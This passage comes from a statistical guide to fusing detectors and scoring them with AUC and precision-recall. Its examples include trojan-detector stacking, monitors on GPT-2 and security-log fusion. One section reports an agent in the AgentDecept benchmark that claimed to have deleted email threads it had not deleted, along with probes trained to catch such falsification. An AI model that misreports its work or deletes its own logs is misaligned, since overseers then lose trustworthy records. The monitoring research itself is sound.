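| 0.0001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |

Stouffer's method behaves like an average and is most sensitive to evidence spread over all the indicators. Using the smallest p-value is a form of the maximum rule. Fisher's method falls between the two, so it is a reasonable choice when the operator does not know what a fault will look like.

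Correlated readings make the combined p-value too small. If two indicators are identical and each gives 0.01, Fisher's method gives 0.001 instead of 0.01. The operator can correct this without any examples of faults by calculating the combined score for a fresh set of healthy sessions and setting the threshold from those scores instead of from the chi-squared formula.

A generalised likelihood ratio test stays closer to the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The operator specifies a family of possible faults, and the test uses whichever member of the family fits the session's readings best. If the family includes any shift of the healthy bell curves, the score becomes

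**x**ᵀ **S**⁻¹ **x**

where **x** lists how far each reading is from its healthy mean. This is the squared distance from the centre of the healthy sessions, adjusted for correlation. The lemma no longer guarantees the best recall. Among 100 faults that raise all four independent readings by 1, the test would catch 14 at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 37 for the average. It would catch 43 of the faults that raise one reading by 3. It also treats unusually low readings as suspicious, unless the operator limits the family to upward shifts.

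All these methods find unusual sessions, which are not necessarily faulty. For example, a healthy session in a rare language may have a tiny p-value on every indicator.

### Choices that ruin a combination

Adding readings with different units is the easiest mistake to make. Suppose two independent indicators each have *d* = 1, but one is recorded in units ten times smaller, so its numbers are ten times larger. A plain sum then depends almost entirely on that indicator. The sum's separation is 1.09 instead of 1.41, and it catches 11 faults instead of 18 at a 1% false alarm rate. Dividing each reading by its standard deviation in healthy sessions prevents this. Ranks or p-values are safer for readings with very long tails.

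Another common error is to estimate more weights than the known faults can support. Suppose the operator has 20 known faults, the four good indicators from the running example and 96 measurements that contain only noise. The operator weights each measurement by its average difference between those 20 faults and the healthy sessions. Many of the noise measurements will seem to differ by chance. Tested on the same 20 faults, the detector would appear to have a separation of about 3 and catch 75% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. On new faults, its separation would be about 1.3 and it would catch 16% at the same false alarm rate. With only the four good indicators, it would catch about 35% of new faults. When faults are scarce, equal weights or weights estimated with a penalty on large values often do better than freely estimated ones.

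The same false confidence appears when an indicator's weight is set using the data that trained it. A probe may have memorised its training sessions and so separate them perfectly, in which case a logistic regression fitted to those sessions will give it nearly all the weight. A standard stacking procedure that Reese and colleagues reproduce has this problem, because it fits both the base detectors and the combining rule to the same data. The usual remedy is to split the data into parts, train the probe on all but one part, score the remaining part, and repeat until every session has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. The combining rule is then fitted to those scores.

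If a reading is missing for reasons unrelated to faults, it should contribute a likelihood ratio of 1, or zero on the log scale. Reese and colleagues replaced missing probabilities with 0.5, which is neutral in a test set where half the models contain trojans. In the running example, where faults are much rarer, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9,999 and would put every session with a missing reading near the top of the ranking. If an assistant can delete its own logs, a missing log may be a sign of a fault, and the operator should treat it as a separate indicator.

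### Stacking detectors of trojans

Reese and colleagues tested stacking on a large scale. In each round of the TrojAI programme, competing teams submitted detectors that gave the probability that a model contained a trojan. For rounds 1 to 9, held between 2020 and 2022, the researchers collected the outputs of every submission that had performed well enough, and trained two kinds of stack on them. One used LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The other compressed the outputs into fewer variables and then used a support vector machine (SVM), a more flexible method.

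The measure was cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.693. The table shows the loss on holdout models, which the teams never had access to.

| Round and task | Detectors in the stack | Best single detector | LASSO stack | SVM stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 5 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
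| 2, images | 12 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 17 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 10 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 20 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment of reviews | 7 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, finding names in text | 14 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8, answering questions | 7 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9, mixed language tasks | 13 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

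A stack had the lowest loss in five of the nine rounds. In four of those, it reduced the loss by between 22% and 42%. But two stacks, LASSO in round 2 and SVM in round 8, did worse than answering 50% every time. Reese and colleagues write that both stacks also won round 6, which contradicts their results. The table's best single detector is the one that did best on the holdout models, which nobody could have known beforehand. If it were chosen by its loss on the test models instead, the stacks would still be ahead in five rounds.

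The researchers conclude that single detectors are currently more reliable. Between the test and holdout models, the best single detector's loss changed by an average of 14%, compared with 51% for the LASSO stack and 60% for the SVM stack. This comparison is unfair to the stacks, because their weights were apparently fitted on the test models. That would make their test losses too low, so their losses would rise sharply on the holdout models even in rounds where they still beat the best single detector. In round 5, for example, the SVM stack's loss rose from 0.087 to 0.179, which was still well below the best single detector's 0.241.

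In all four rounds that the stacks lost, the detector with the lowest test loss had a loss at least 16% higher on the holdout models. In four of the five rounds that the stacks won, its loss changed by less than 10%. Some of the rise is expected, because picking the lowest test loss favors detectors that got lucky on the test set. But the pattern suggests that learned weights are riskiest when new cases differ from the ones used to learn them.

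Reese and colleagues also blame similarity between the detectors. They had expected stacking to work partly because of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under that theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But the detectors were far from independent. In round 2, the five with the lowest test losses were all versions from one team. Across the rounds, the average correlation between detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87.

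Yet correlation does not explain which stacks failed. Round 7 had one of the highest average correlations and one of the largest improvements, while the stacks failed in round 6, which had the lowest average correlation. The correlations also pool equal numbers of trojaned and clean models. That alone would give two detectors with *d* = 2 a correlation of 0.5, even if they were independent within each class.

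In a second study, covering rounds 3 and 6, the researchers instead combined the detectors with random forests, which average the outputs of many small decision trees. In round 6, a random forest using the same seven detectors with which both stacks had failed reached a holdout loss of 0.203, compared with 0.296 for the best single detector. This may be partly because the detectors' outputs differed in scale. Some gave only 11 or 12 different probabilities, and others gave a different one for almost every model. Decision trees use only the order of the values, so they handle this mixture better than a weighted sum does.

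Forests that combined detectors from several teams also beat forests limited to one team's detectors. In round 3, the best single-team forest had a loss of 0.233, while a forest of all 17 detectors had a loss of 0.148. A forest of five detectors, chosen to be accurate but different from one another, had a loss of 0.149. One of the five came from the team whose own forest was the worst of the three.

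About half the test models in both studies were trojaned, and cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities across the whole set, so a stack with a low loss may still raise too many false alarms when only one case in 10,000 is faulty. The studies also ended before the programme moved on to large language models. In a language-model round in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0, but when researchers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst detector's performance fell to roughly chance. Combining indicators cannot prevent such a failure if none of them carries information about the fault.

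### Combining two monitors with AND and OR

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tests the simpler rules in a small experiment on feature monitors. The experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". One monitor tracked a feature inside the model that becomes active when the model is about to name a particular person. The other was a hand-written rule that found the name occurring only once in the sentence.

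The feature monitor and the hand-written rule both caught every positive case. The feature monitor had a false alarm rate of 1% on familiar sentences, 3% on sentences with new content words and 4% on sentences with a new structure. The rule had no false alarms. Joining the two with AND therefore gave full recall and no false alarms, while OR gave the same false alarm rates as the feature monitor alone.

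The hand-written rule, one of the two monitors, made no mistakes on this test, so the AND rule could not improve on it. Munigety nevertheless describes the AND rule as strictly better than either monitor. For the same reason, the test can't show that the two monitors make different mistakes.

A more realistic follow-up calculation assumed that the hand-written rule failed 5% of the time, that 2% of queries contained an error, that a missed error cost $50 and that a false alarm cost $0.42. Under these assumptions, the feature monitor alone, with a high threshold, was cheapest at $8.96 per 1,000 queries. It caught 99% of the errors, whereas the AND rule could catch at most 94%, and its misses alone would cost about $60. OR became cheapest when the assumed error rate rose to 20%.

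At given thresholds, an AND rule can never catch more faults than either monitor alone, so the case for it weakens as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. Munigety also claims that AND wins when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, which is backwards. Adding a second monitor with AND helps only if the benefit of fewer false alarms outweighs the harm of the extra missed faults.

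### Adding up faint anomalies in security logs

Security teams have the same problem on a larger scale. An intruder may log in at an odd hour, use an unfamiliar device and read slightly more data than usual, and none of these events justifies an alarm by itself. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company with 200 employees, about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. Detection rules and models of normal behaviour turned the events into signals, and several fusion rules added up the signals for each user, device or service.

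In one experiment, each attacker left three faint anomalies on the same person or service, a few hours apart. Rules that checked each event separately detected 25% of these attackers. A rule that combined signals and gave more weight to rare ones detected 70%, with about 30 false alarms a day.

That fusion rule is a form of noisy-OR. Each user or service has a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and a new signal of weight *w* changes it to

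1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Each signal has a weight *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10), where *s* is the signal's score and *f* is the number of times a day that its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day, and less than 0.01 if it fires a thousand times. Signals with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, above the alarm threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours if no new signals arrive.

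Canale compared this with other ways of combining the same signals by measuring the share of attacks each one found before false alarms exceeded ten a day.

| Combining rule | Recall at its usual threshold | False alarms a day at that threshold | Recall within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR without rarity weights | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
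| Noisy-OR, requiring separate detectors to agree | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Noisy-OR with rarity weights | 62% | 30 | 49% |

The sum and the rarity-weighted rule found almost the same share of attacks at their usual thresholds, but the sum ranked the attacks far lower. This may be because attacks are so rare that nearly every firing of a rule is a false alarm, which makes *f* close to a count of false alarms. Dividing by *f* therefore has roughly the same effect as dividing by the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and it needs no labelled attacks.

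Labelled attacks helped when they were available. Canale trained two rules, stacking and naive Bayes, on three simulated worlds and tested them on seven others. With at most ten false alarms a day, stacking found 59% of the attacks and the rarity-weighted rule found 45%. Naive Bayes found 37%, possibly because it treated the signals as independent when many were reactions to the same event. Stacking still found 59% when its training data contained only 16 of the 26 attack types.

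Adding up evidence over time also risks more false alarms, because healthy users accumulate odd events too. When Canale lengthened the half-life of the risk from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 to 120 a day, and recall within the limit of ten fell from 56% to 33%. An AI service operator who adds up each user's signals over several weeks would face the same problem.

The evidence must also be assigned to the right account. Without the table that links devices to their owners, a person and their laptop were treated as two separate suspects, each with half the evidence. Recall hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day because the person and the laptop could each raise one.

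Rarity weights fail when a fault's only symptom becomes common. Once the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the signal "program never seen before" lost almost all its weight, and recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

The advantage of fusion was less clear outside Canale's simulator. On CERT, a synthetic dataset of insider threats, models of normal behaviour found 53% of the insiders within ten false alarms a day without fusion. Plain noisy-OR found 46% and the rarity-weighted version found 30%. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included 169 attacks by a hired red team, the rarity-weighted rule raised about three false alarms a day and detected none of the attacks. Those records came from a single source, and the attackers' logins resembled millions of harmless first-time logins. Canale's simulator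 had 35 sources with reliable links between them, so a weak signal in one log usually had support from another.

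## Measuring the detector with the area under the curve

At their usual thresholds, two of the rules in Canale's simulation found almost the same share of attacks, but one raised 399 false alarms a day and the other 30. Comparing detectors at one threshold each confuses how well a detector ranks cases with where the operator set the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this by showing recall and the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the quick measure used so far of how well a detector separates the two classes.

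### From scores to a curve

Suppose a detector gives three faulty sessions the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and five healthy sessions the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The operator starts with a threshold so high that nothing raises an alarm, then lowers it past one score at a time.

| Threshold just below | Session that now raises an alarm | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | faulty | 1/3 | 0 |
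| 0.7 | healthy | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.6 | faulty | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | healthy | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.4 | faulty | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.3 | healthy | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0.2 | healthy | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0.1 | healthy | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. With three faulty sessions and five healthy ones, each faulty session moves the curve up by a third, and each healthy session moves it right by a fifth. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up and then straight across, so the area under it is 1. Random scores give a diagonal line on average, with an area of 0.5.

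In this example, each healthy session adds to the area a strip one fifth wide and as tall as the share of faulty sessions that score above it. The five heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.80. Counting pairs of one faulty and one healthy session gives the same answer. The faulty session at 0.9 scores above all five healthy ones, the one at 0.6 above four, and the one at 0.4 above three, so 12 of the 15 pairs are correctly ordered, or 0.80. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

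### Why the base rate makes no difference

Now suppose there are 1,000 copies of each healthy session. The detector orders 12,000 of 15,000 pairs correctly, so the AUC is still 0.80. But the threshold that catches all three faults raises 2,000 false alarms instead of two.

The AUC is convenient for comparing indicators because it doesn't depend on how common faults are. An operator can measure an indicator on a test set that is half faulty and expect about the same AUC in live traffic, as long as the faulty and healthy sessions are of the same kinds. Precision measured on that test set would be far higher than in live traffic, where faults are rare.

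For the same reason, the AUC is a poor guide to the number of alarms. One minus the AUC is the share of healthy sessions that score higher than a faulty one, averaged over the faulty sessions. With an AUC of 0.89, the average faulty session in the running example would have about 110,000 healthy sessions ranked above it. Even with an AUC of 0.999, it would have 1,000.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a detector that caught half of the positive cases at a false alarm rate of 16%. With ten times as many negative cases, the share of alarms that were real fell from about three quarters to one quarter, but the ROC curve did not change.

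### How few faults limit the AUC

An AUC from a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the rarer class. In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used approximation for its standard error. Write *A* for the AUC, *n*<sub>f</sub> for the number of faulty cases and *n*<sub>h</sub> for the number of healthy ones. Then

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*<sub>f</sub> − 1)(*Q*<sub>1</sub> − *A*²) + (*n*<sub>h</sub> − 1)(*Q*<sub>2</sub> − *A*²)] / (*n*<sub>f</sub> *n*<sub>h</sub>)

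*Q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that two random faulty cases both outscore the same healthy one, and the formula approximates it by *A* / (2 − *A*). *Q*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that one faulty case outscores two random healthy ones, approximated by 2*A*² / (1 + *A*). For an AUC of 0.89, the formula gives:

| Faulty cases | Healthy cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.049 |
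| 20 | 10,000 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.015 |

Once healthy cases outnumber faults ten to one, adding more barely reduces the standard error of the AUC. The error is then roughly √((*Q*<sub>2</sub> − *A*²) / *n*<sub>f</sub>), so halving it takes four times as many faults. Three uncorrelated indicators with *d* = 1 have a combined AUC of 0.890, while three with every pair correlated 0.5 have an AUC of 0.807. With 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval around 0.890 runs from about 0.80 to 0.98, so a test of that size could not reliably distinguish the two detectors.

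### Comparing a fused detector with its best component

An operator usually wants to know whether the fused detector beats the best single indicator. Suppose the fused detector has an AUC of 0.89 and the indicator has 0.76, both measured on the same 20 faults and 10,000 healthy sessions. A set of unusually obvious faults would raise both AUCs, and this shared error cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference is therefore smaller than the 0.079 that independent estimates would give. With a standard error of 0.079, a difference of 0.13 wouldn't be convincing.

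The DeLong test, from 1988, takes this into account. For each faulty session, the analyst computes the share of healthy sessions that it outscores, once for each detector. In the small example above, those shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and their average is the AUC. The analyst then subtracts one detector's share from the other's for each faulty session, and does the same for each healthy session, using the share of faulty sessions that outscore it. The squared standard error of the difference in AUC is the variance of these differences among faulty sessions divided by the number of faulty sessions, plus the variance among healthy sessions divided by the number of healthy sessions. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls to 0.057, and the difference is 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.6.

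The test assumes that both scoring rules were fixed before anyone looked at the test data. A fusion rule fitted to the same data breaks this assumption. Suppose an operator takes ten measurements that contain only noise and weights each by the difference between its average in 20 sessions with known faults and its average in the healthy sessions. On those same sessions, the weighted sum would have an AUC of about 0.69, nearly three standard errors above 0.5.

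Fitting only one extra weight causes a different problem. If the new indicator adds nothing, the fitted fusion is almost a copy of the old detector. The difference in AUC and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a bell curve. This makes the test's p-values inaccurate, so it can miss real improvements.

The remedy is to split the data into parts, or folds, as in stacking, and to make every analysis choice without using the test fold. These choices include selecting and scaling the indicators, fitting the weights, and picking the best single indicator, whose score is also inflated if it is picked on the test data. Sessions from the same user or the same test template belong in the same fold.

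With 20 faults and five folds, each fold contains only four faults, so it makes sense to pool the scores before calculating the AUC. The five fitted detectors may use slightly different scales, and converting each score to its rank among the healthy sessions in its fold corrects for this. The DeLong test on pooled scores is still approximate, because the five detectors share most of their training data. A separate, untouched test set avoids this problem, but it uses up faults that could have helped set the weights.

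### Detectors with equal AUCs

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different numbers of faults at the threshold the operator sets. Suppose both have an AUC of 0.80, and their scores in healthy sessions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In faulty sessions, the first detector's scores also have a standard deviation of 1, but the second's have a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how many of the 100 daily faults each would catch.

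| False alarm rate | Faulty standard deviation 1 | Faulty standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 27 |
| 1% | 13 | 41 |
| 10% | 46 | 62 |
| 50% | 88 | 83 |

The ROC curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 31%. Above that rate, the first detector is slightly better, which makes up for its large disadvantage at lower rates in the AUC. But in the running example, a 31% false alarm rate means more than 300,000 false alarms a day, so the operator would never use the part of the curve where the first detector is better. A detector with equal standard deviations would need an AUC of 0.96 to catch 27 faults at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

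This can also happen when scores don't follow bell curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two detectors with an AUC of 0.8, the first designed to rank many positive cases at the very top and the second not to. Given their score distributions, recall at a 1% false alarm rate would be 32% for the first and 4% for the second.

### A probe for agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents, shows the same gap. It tests nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The benchmark has 477 versions of 257 tasks, each with some pressure that might tempt an agent to mislead the user, such as a corrupted file or an order from a manager. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

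A language model judged whether each agent's report matched the record of what the agent had done. It found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's trajectories and none of Claude Opus 5's, excluding trajectories on which it reached no clear verdict. Most of the deceptive cases were falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Concealment (leaving out a material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording) were less common.

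Zhang and colleagues then replayed the trajectories through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe for each kind of deception on its internal activations. A trajectory's score was the highest score that a probe gave to any token in the agent's text. A combined detector raised an alarm when any of the three probes crossed its threshold. The table shows the results on real trajectories from Gemini models.

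| | Falsification probe | Three probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive / other trajectories | 37 / 295 | 39 / 293 |
| AUC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | 18.9% (7) | 17.9% (7) |
| Recall at 2% | 56.8% (21) | 35.9% (14) |
| Recall at 5% | 100% (37) | 74.4% (29) |

The detector had an AUC of 0.979 but a recall of 19% at a 1% false alarm rate. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUC would mean a recall of 71% at the same false alarm rate. The low recall is plausible because, on average, about six of the 295 other trajectories (2%) outscored a falsifying one, and a 1% false alarm rate allows only about three above the threshold.

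Zhang and colleagues set the false alarm rates per neutral turn but measured recall per trajectory. Trajectories averaged 16 turns, so a 2% rate per turn could mean false alarms in as many as 28% of honest trajectories if errors were independent. The AUC of 0.979 suggests that the true figure is much lower, assuming it compares whole trajectories. At the 2% setting, the probe missed 16 of the 37 falsifying trajectories, and every honest trajectory that raised a false alarm scored higher than all 16. If more than about 5% of honest trajectories had raised false alarms, the AUC would have been below 0.979.

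Both results are also uncertain because they rest on so few faults. The 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 34% for 7 out of 37 and about 41% to 71% for 21 out of 37. The AUC is more stable, with a standard error of about 0.017, but it leaves out what an operator most needs to know.

Combining the probes did not help. The combined detector had only two more trajectories to catch than the falsification probe, but at the 2% setting it caught seven fewer. An OR rule cannot catch fewer faults than one of its components at the same threshold. The falsification probe must therefore have had a stricter threshold inside the combination, probably to allow for false alarms from the other two probes.

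### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between two chosen false alarm rates. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average recall in the range. For the two detectors with an AUC of 0.80, the average recall at false alarm rates below 1% is about 8% and 35%. This range is only a hundredth of the curve's full width, so even perfect recall there would contribute only 0.01 to the full AUC.

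If the operator already knows the false alarm rate, recall at that rate is the simplest measure. Choosing weights by this measure can give a different detector from choosing them by AUC, as Meisner and colleagues showed with three simulated markers. They fitted three weighted sums of the markers on 400 cases and 400 controls, then tested them on 10,000 of each. At a 20% false alarm rate, logistic regression had a recall of 18%, below the 20% expected from flagging people at random. Weights chosen for the highest AUC reached 24%, and weights chosen for recall at that false alarm rate reached 34%. The markers had skewed distributions that logistic regression fitted poorly, so the gap would often be smaller with other data.

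Narrow measures are noisier, since only ten of 10,000 healthy sessions lie above a threshold with a 0.1% false alarm rate. Meisner and colleagues also note that the partial AUC over a narrow range is hard to optimise because it is often close to zero. It is sensible to choose the range or rate before seeing the results, because an analyst who tries several will find one that favours the new detector.

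### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Random scores give a flat line at the base rate, which is 0.0001 in the running example. Averaging the precision at each fault's score is a common way to estimate the area under the curve. In the small example, the three precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the area is 0.76. With 1,000 copies of each healthy session, this area falls to 0.33, while the AUC remains 0.80.

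Many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve when positive cases are rare. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain that when there are many negative cases, a large change in the number of false alarms may barely change the false alarm rate. Precision instead compares false alarms with correct alarms. They give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. One detector has an AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, because it ranks over half the positive cases near the top. The other has a higher AUC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038.

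They also proved that, on a given dataset, one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross.

Drawing straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve is a mistake, because precision does not change linearly with recall. Davis and Goadrich describe a curve with one measured point, at 2% recall and 100% precision. Straight lines from that point to the ends of the curve give an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031.

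Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar disagreement in real data when they tested five programs that search for microRNA genes. On one test set, with 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUC (0.886) but a precision-recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 but the highest precision-recall area of the five, 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that precision-recall plots are more informative for imbalanced data.

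McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject imbalance as a general reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They show that the two areas differ in how they weight false alarms:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

Precision-recall area = 1 − (share of healthy cases) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

Both averages are taken over thresholds set at the scores of the faulty cases, and FPR is the false alarm rate at each threshold. Dividing by the share of cases flagged gives much more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

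In the small example, the healthy session at 0.7 ranks just above the faulty one at 0.6, and the healthy session at 0.5 just above the faulty one at 0.4. Swapping either pair would raise the AUC from 0.80 to 0.87. Swapping the higher pair would raise the precision-recall area by 0.11, but swapping the lower pair would raise it by only 0.05. McDermott and colleagues prove that this difference between the two measures holds in general, whatever the base rate. They argue that the choice between them should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positive cases are.

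They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups where positive cases are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. When they repeatedly picked the random change that most improved the precision-recall area, the AUC for the group with fewer positives fell. On real datasets the effect was mild and mixed, but it grew with the difference between the groups' base rates. If deception were more common in coding sessions than in medical ones, tuning a detector this way might improve it mostly for coding.

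The claim that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data has also spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. Some sources recommend looking at the whole precision-recall curve, which is different from comparing detectors by its area.

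Whether the AUC suits screening depends mainly on whether the operator can use a low threshold. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for early cancer screening because missed cases are so harmful that doctors will set the threshold low, which makes mistakes at low scores matter most. In the running example, missed faults may be just as harmful, but reviewers cannot check hundreds of thousands of sessions a day. They can check only the top of the ranking, so McDermott and colleagues' reasoning favours a measure that concentrates there.

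Even then, the wrong detector can have the larger precision-recall area if faults make up a larger share of the test set than of live traffic. Suppose detector X ranks one of three faults above every healthy session and the other two just below the top half of healthy sessions. Detector Y ranks all three just below the top 10% of healthy sessions. With 10 healthy sessions, Y has the larger area, 0.64 compared with 0.55. With 1,000 healthy sessions, X's area is 0.34 and Y's is 0.02. An analyst should calculate the area at the base rate expected in live traffic, or use recall at a fixed false alarm rate, which does not depend on the base rate.

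### Hand's objection to the AUC

The statistician David Hand has a more basic objection. Choosing a threshold implies a view of how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. An analyst who doesn't know this ratio could take a range of plausible ratios, find the detector's lowest achievable loss at each one, and compute a weighted average of the losses. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) showed that the AUC is equivalent to such an average, but that the weight on each ratio depends on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUC may therefore apply different assumptions about relative harm to each, even though the harm of a missed fault doesn't depend on which detector missed it.

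Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector. He tried both measures on two models that predict whether bank customers will be good or bad borrowers. The second model had a higher AUC than the first (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). The example shows only that the order can change, because both models were close to useless and Hand gave no margins of error.

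The original default weights are also unsuitable for rare faults. They treat the two kinds of error evenly and put only 0.03% of their weight on cases where a missed fault is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. When one session in 10,000 has a fault, a weak detector is hardly worth using unless a miss is far more than 99 times as bad. In the notes to their software for the measure, Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend a later default designed for heavily unbalanced data. An operator who knows roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm should use that estimate instead.

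Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the objection applies to only one interpretation of the AUC. The share of correctly ordered pairs means the same thing for every detector. The problem with costs arises because Hand assumes that the operator always chooses the best threshold for the costs, an assumption Flach and colleagues consider too optimistic. If the operator instead uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss falls linearly as the AUC rises. This justifies using the AUC as a measure of average loss under those conditions, but few operators would set a threshold that way.

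Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) later restated the objection without mentioning costs, but they made an exception for screening. When reviewers can check only a fixed share of cases, the operator sets each detector's threshold to flag that share, so it is reasonable for thresholds to differ between detectors. The AUC is then consistent across detectors, but it treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. An operator whose reviewers can check at most 1% of sessions could instead average recall over shares from 0% to 1%. When faults are rare, this average is almost exactly the partial AUC up to a 1% false alarm rate.

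## How many alarms are false when faults are rare

Recall at a fixed false alarm rate measures how well a detector ranks sessions, but the people who review its alarms need to know its precision. Before deploying the detector, an operator can estimate its precision from its recall, its false alarm rate and the base rate.

### From counts to a formula

The fused detector with three independent indicators, each with *d* = 1, has a recall of 27.6% at a 1% false alarm rate. On an average day in the running example, 27.6 of the 100 faulty sessions raise an alarm, and so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones. Precision is therefore 27.6 / (27.6 + 9,999) = 0.28%, or one real fault in about 363 alarms.

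The same steps work for any detector. Write π for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false alarm rate. Out of *N* sessions, π*N* are faulty, and π*RN* of those raise an alarm. The other (1 − π)*N* are healthy, and (1 − π)*FN* of those raise an alarm. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels *N* and gives Bayes' rule:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The table applies the formula to a million sessions at three base rates, with recall and the false alarm rate unchanged.

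| Base rate | Faulty sessions | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 2,760 | 9,900 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 276 | 9,990 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 28 | 9,999 | 0.28% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row. Precision falls because there are fewer faults to find. Once precision is low, making faults ten times rarer divides it by about ten. Whether alarms with a precision of 0.28% are still worth a reviewer's time depends on how much harm a missed fault does.

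The formula is easier to remember as odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds that any session is faulty, multiplied by *R* / *F*, the likelihood ratio of an alarm. Here that ratio is 27.6, so odds of 1:9,999 become 27.6:9,999.

The ratio of 27.6 is an average over all scores above the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves, sessions that only just cross the threshold have a likelihood ratio of 12.5, and about one in 800 of them is faulty. Among sessions with a score of 4, measured in standard deviations of the healthy scores, about one in 45 is faulty. Reviewers who start with the highest scores will find faults sooner than the average precision suggests.

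The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. A session that raises no alarm is 99.993% likely to be healthy, compared with 99.99% for a randomly chosen session.

### How strong an alarm has to be

Solving the formula for *R* / *F* shows how good a detector must be. If at least a share α of the alarms should be real, then

*R* / *F* ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

For at least half the alarms to be real, recall must be at least (1 − π) / π times the false alarm rate, where π is the base rate of faults. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the multiple is 9,999.

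| Base rate | Ratio needed for 10% precision | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 9,999 | 89,991 |

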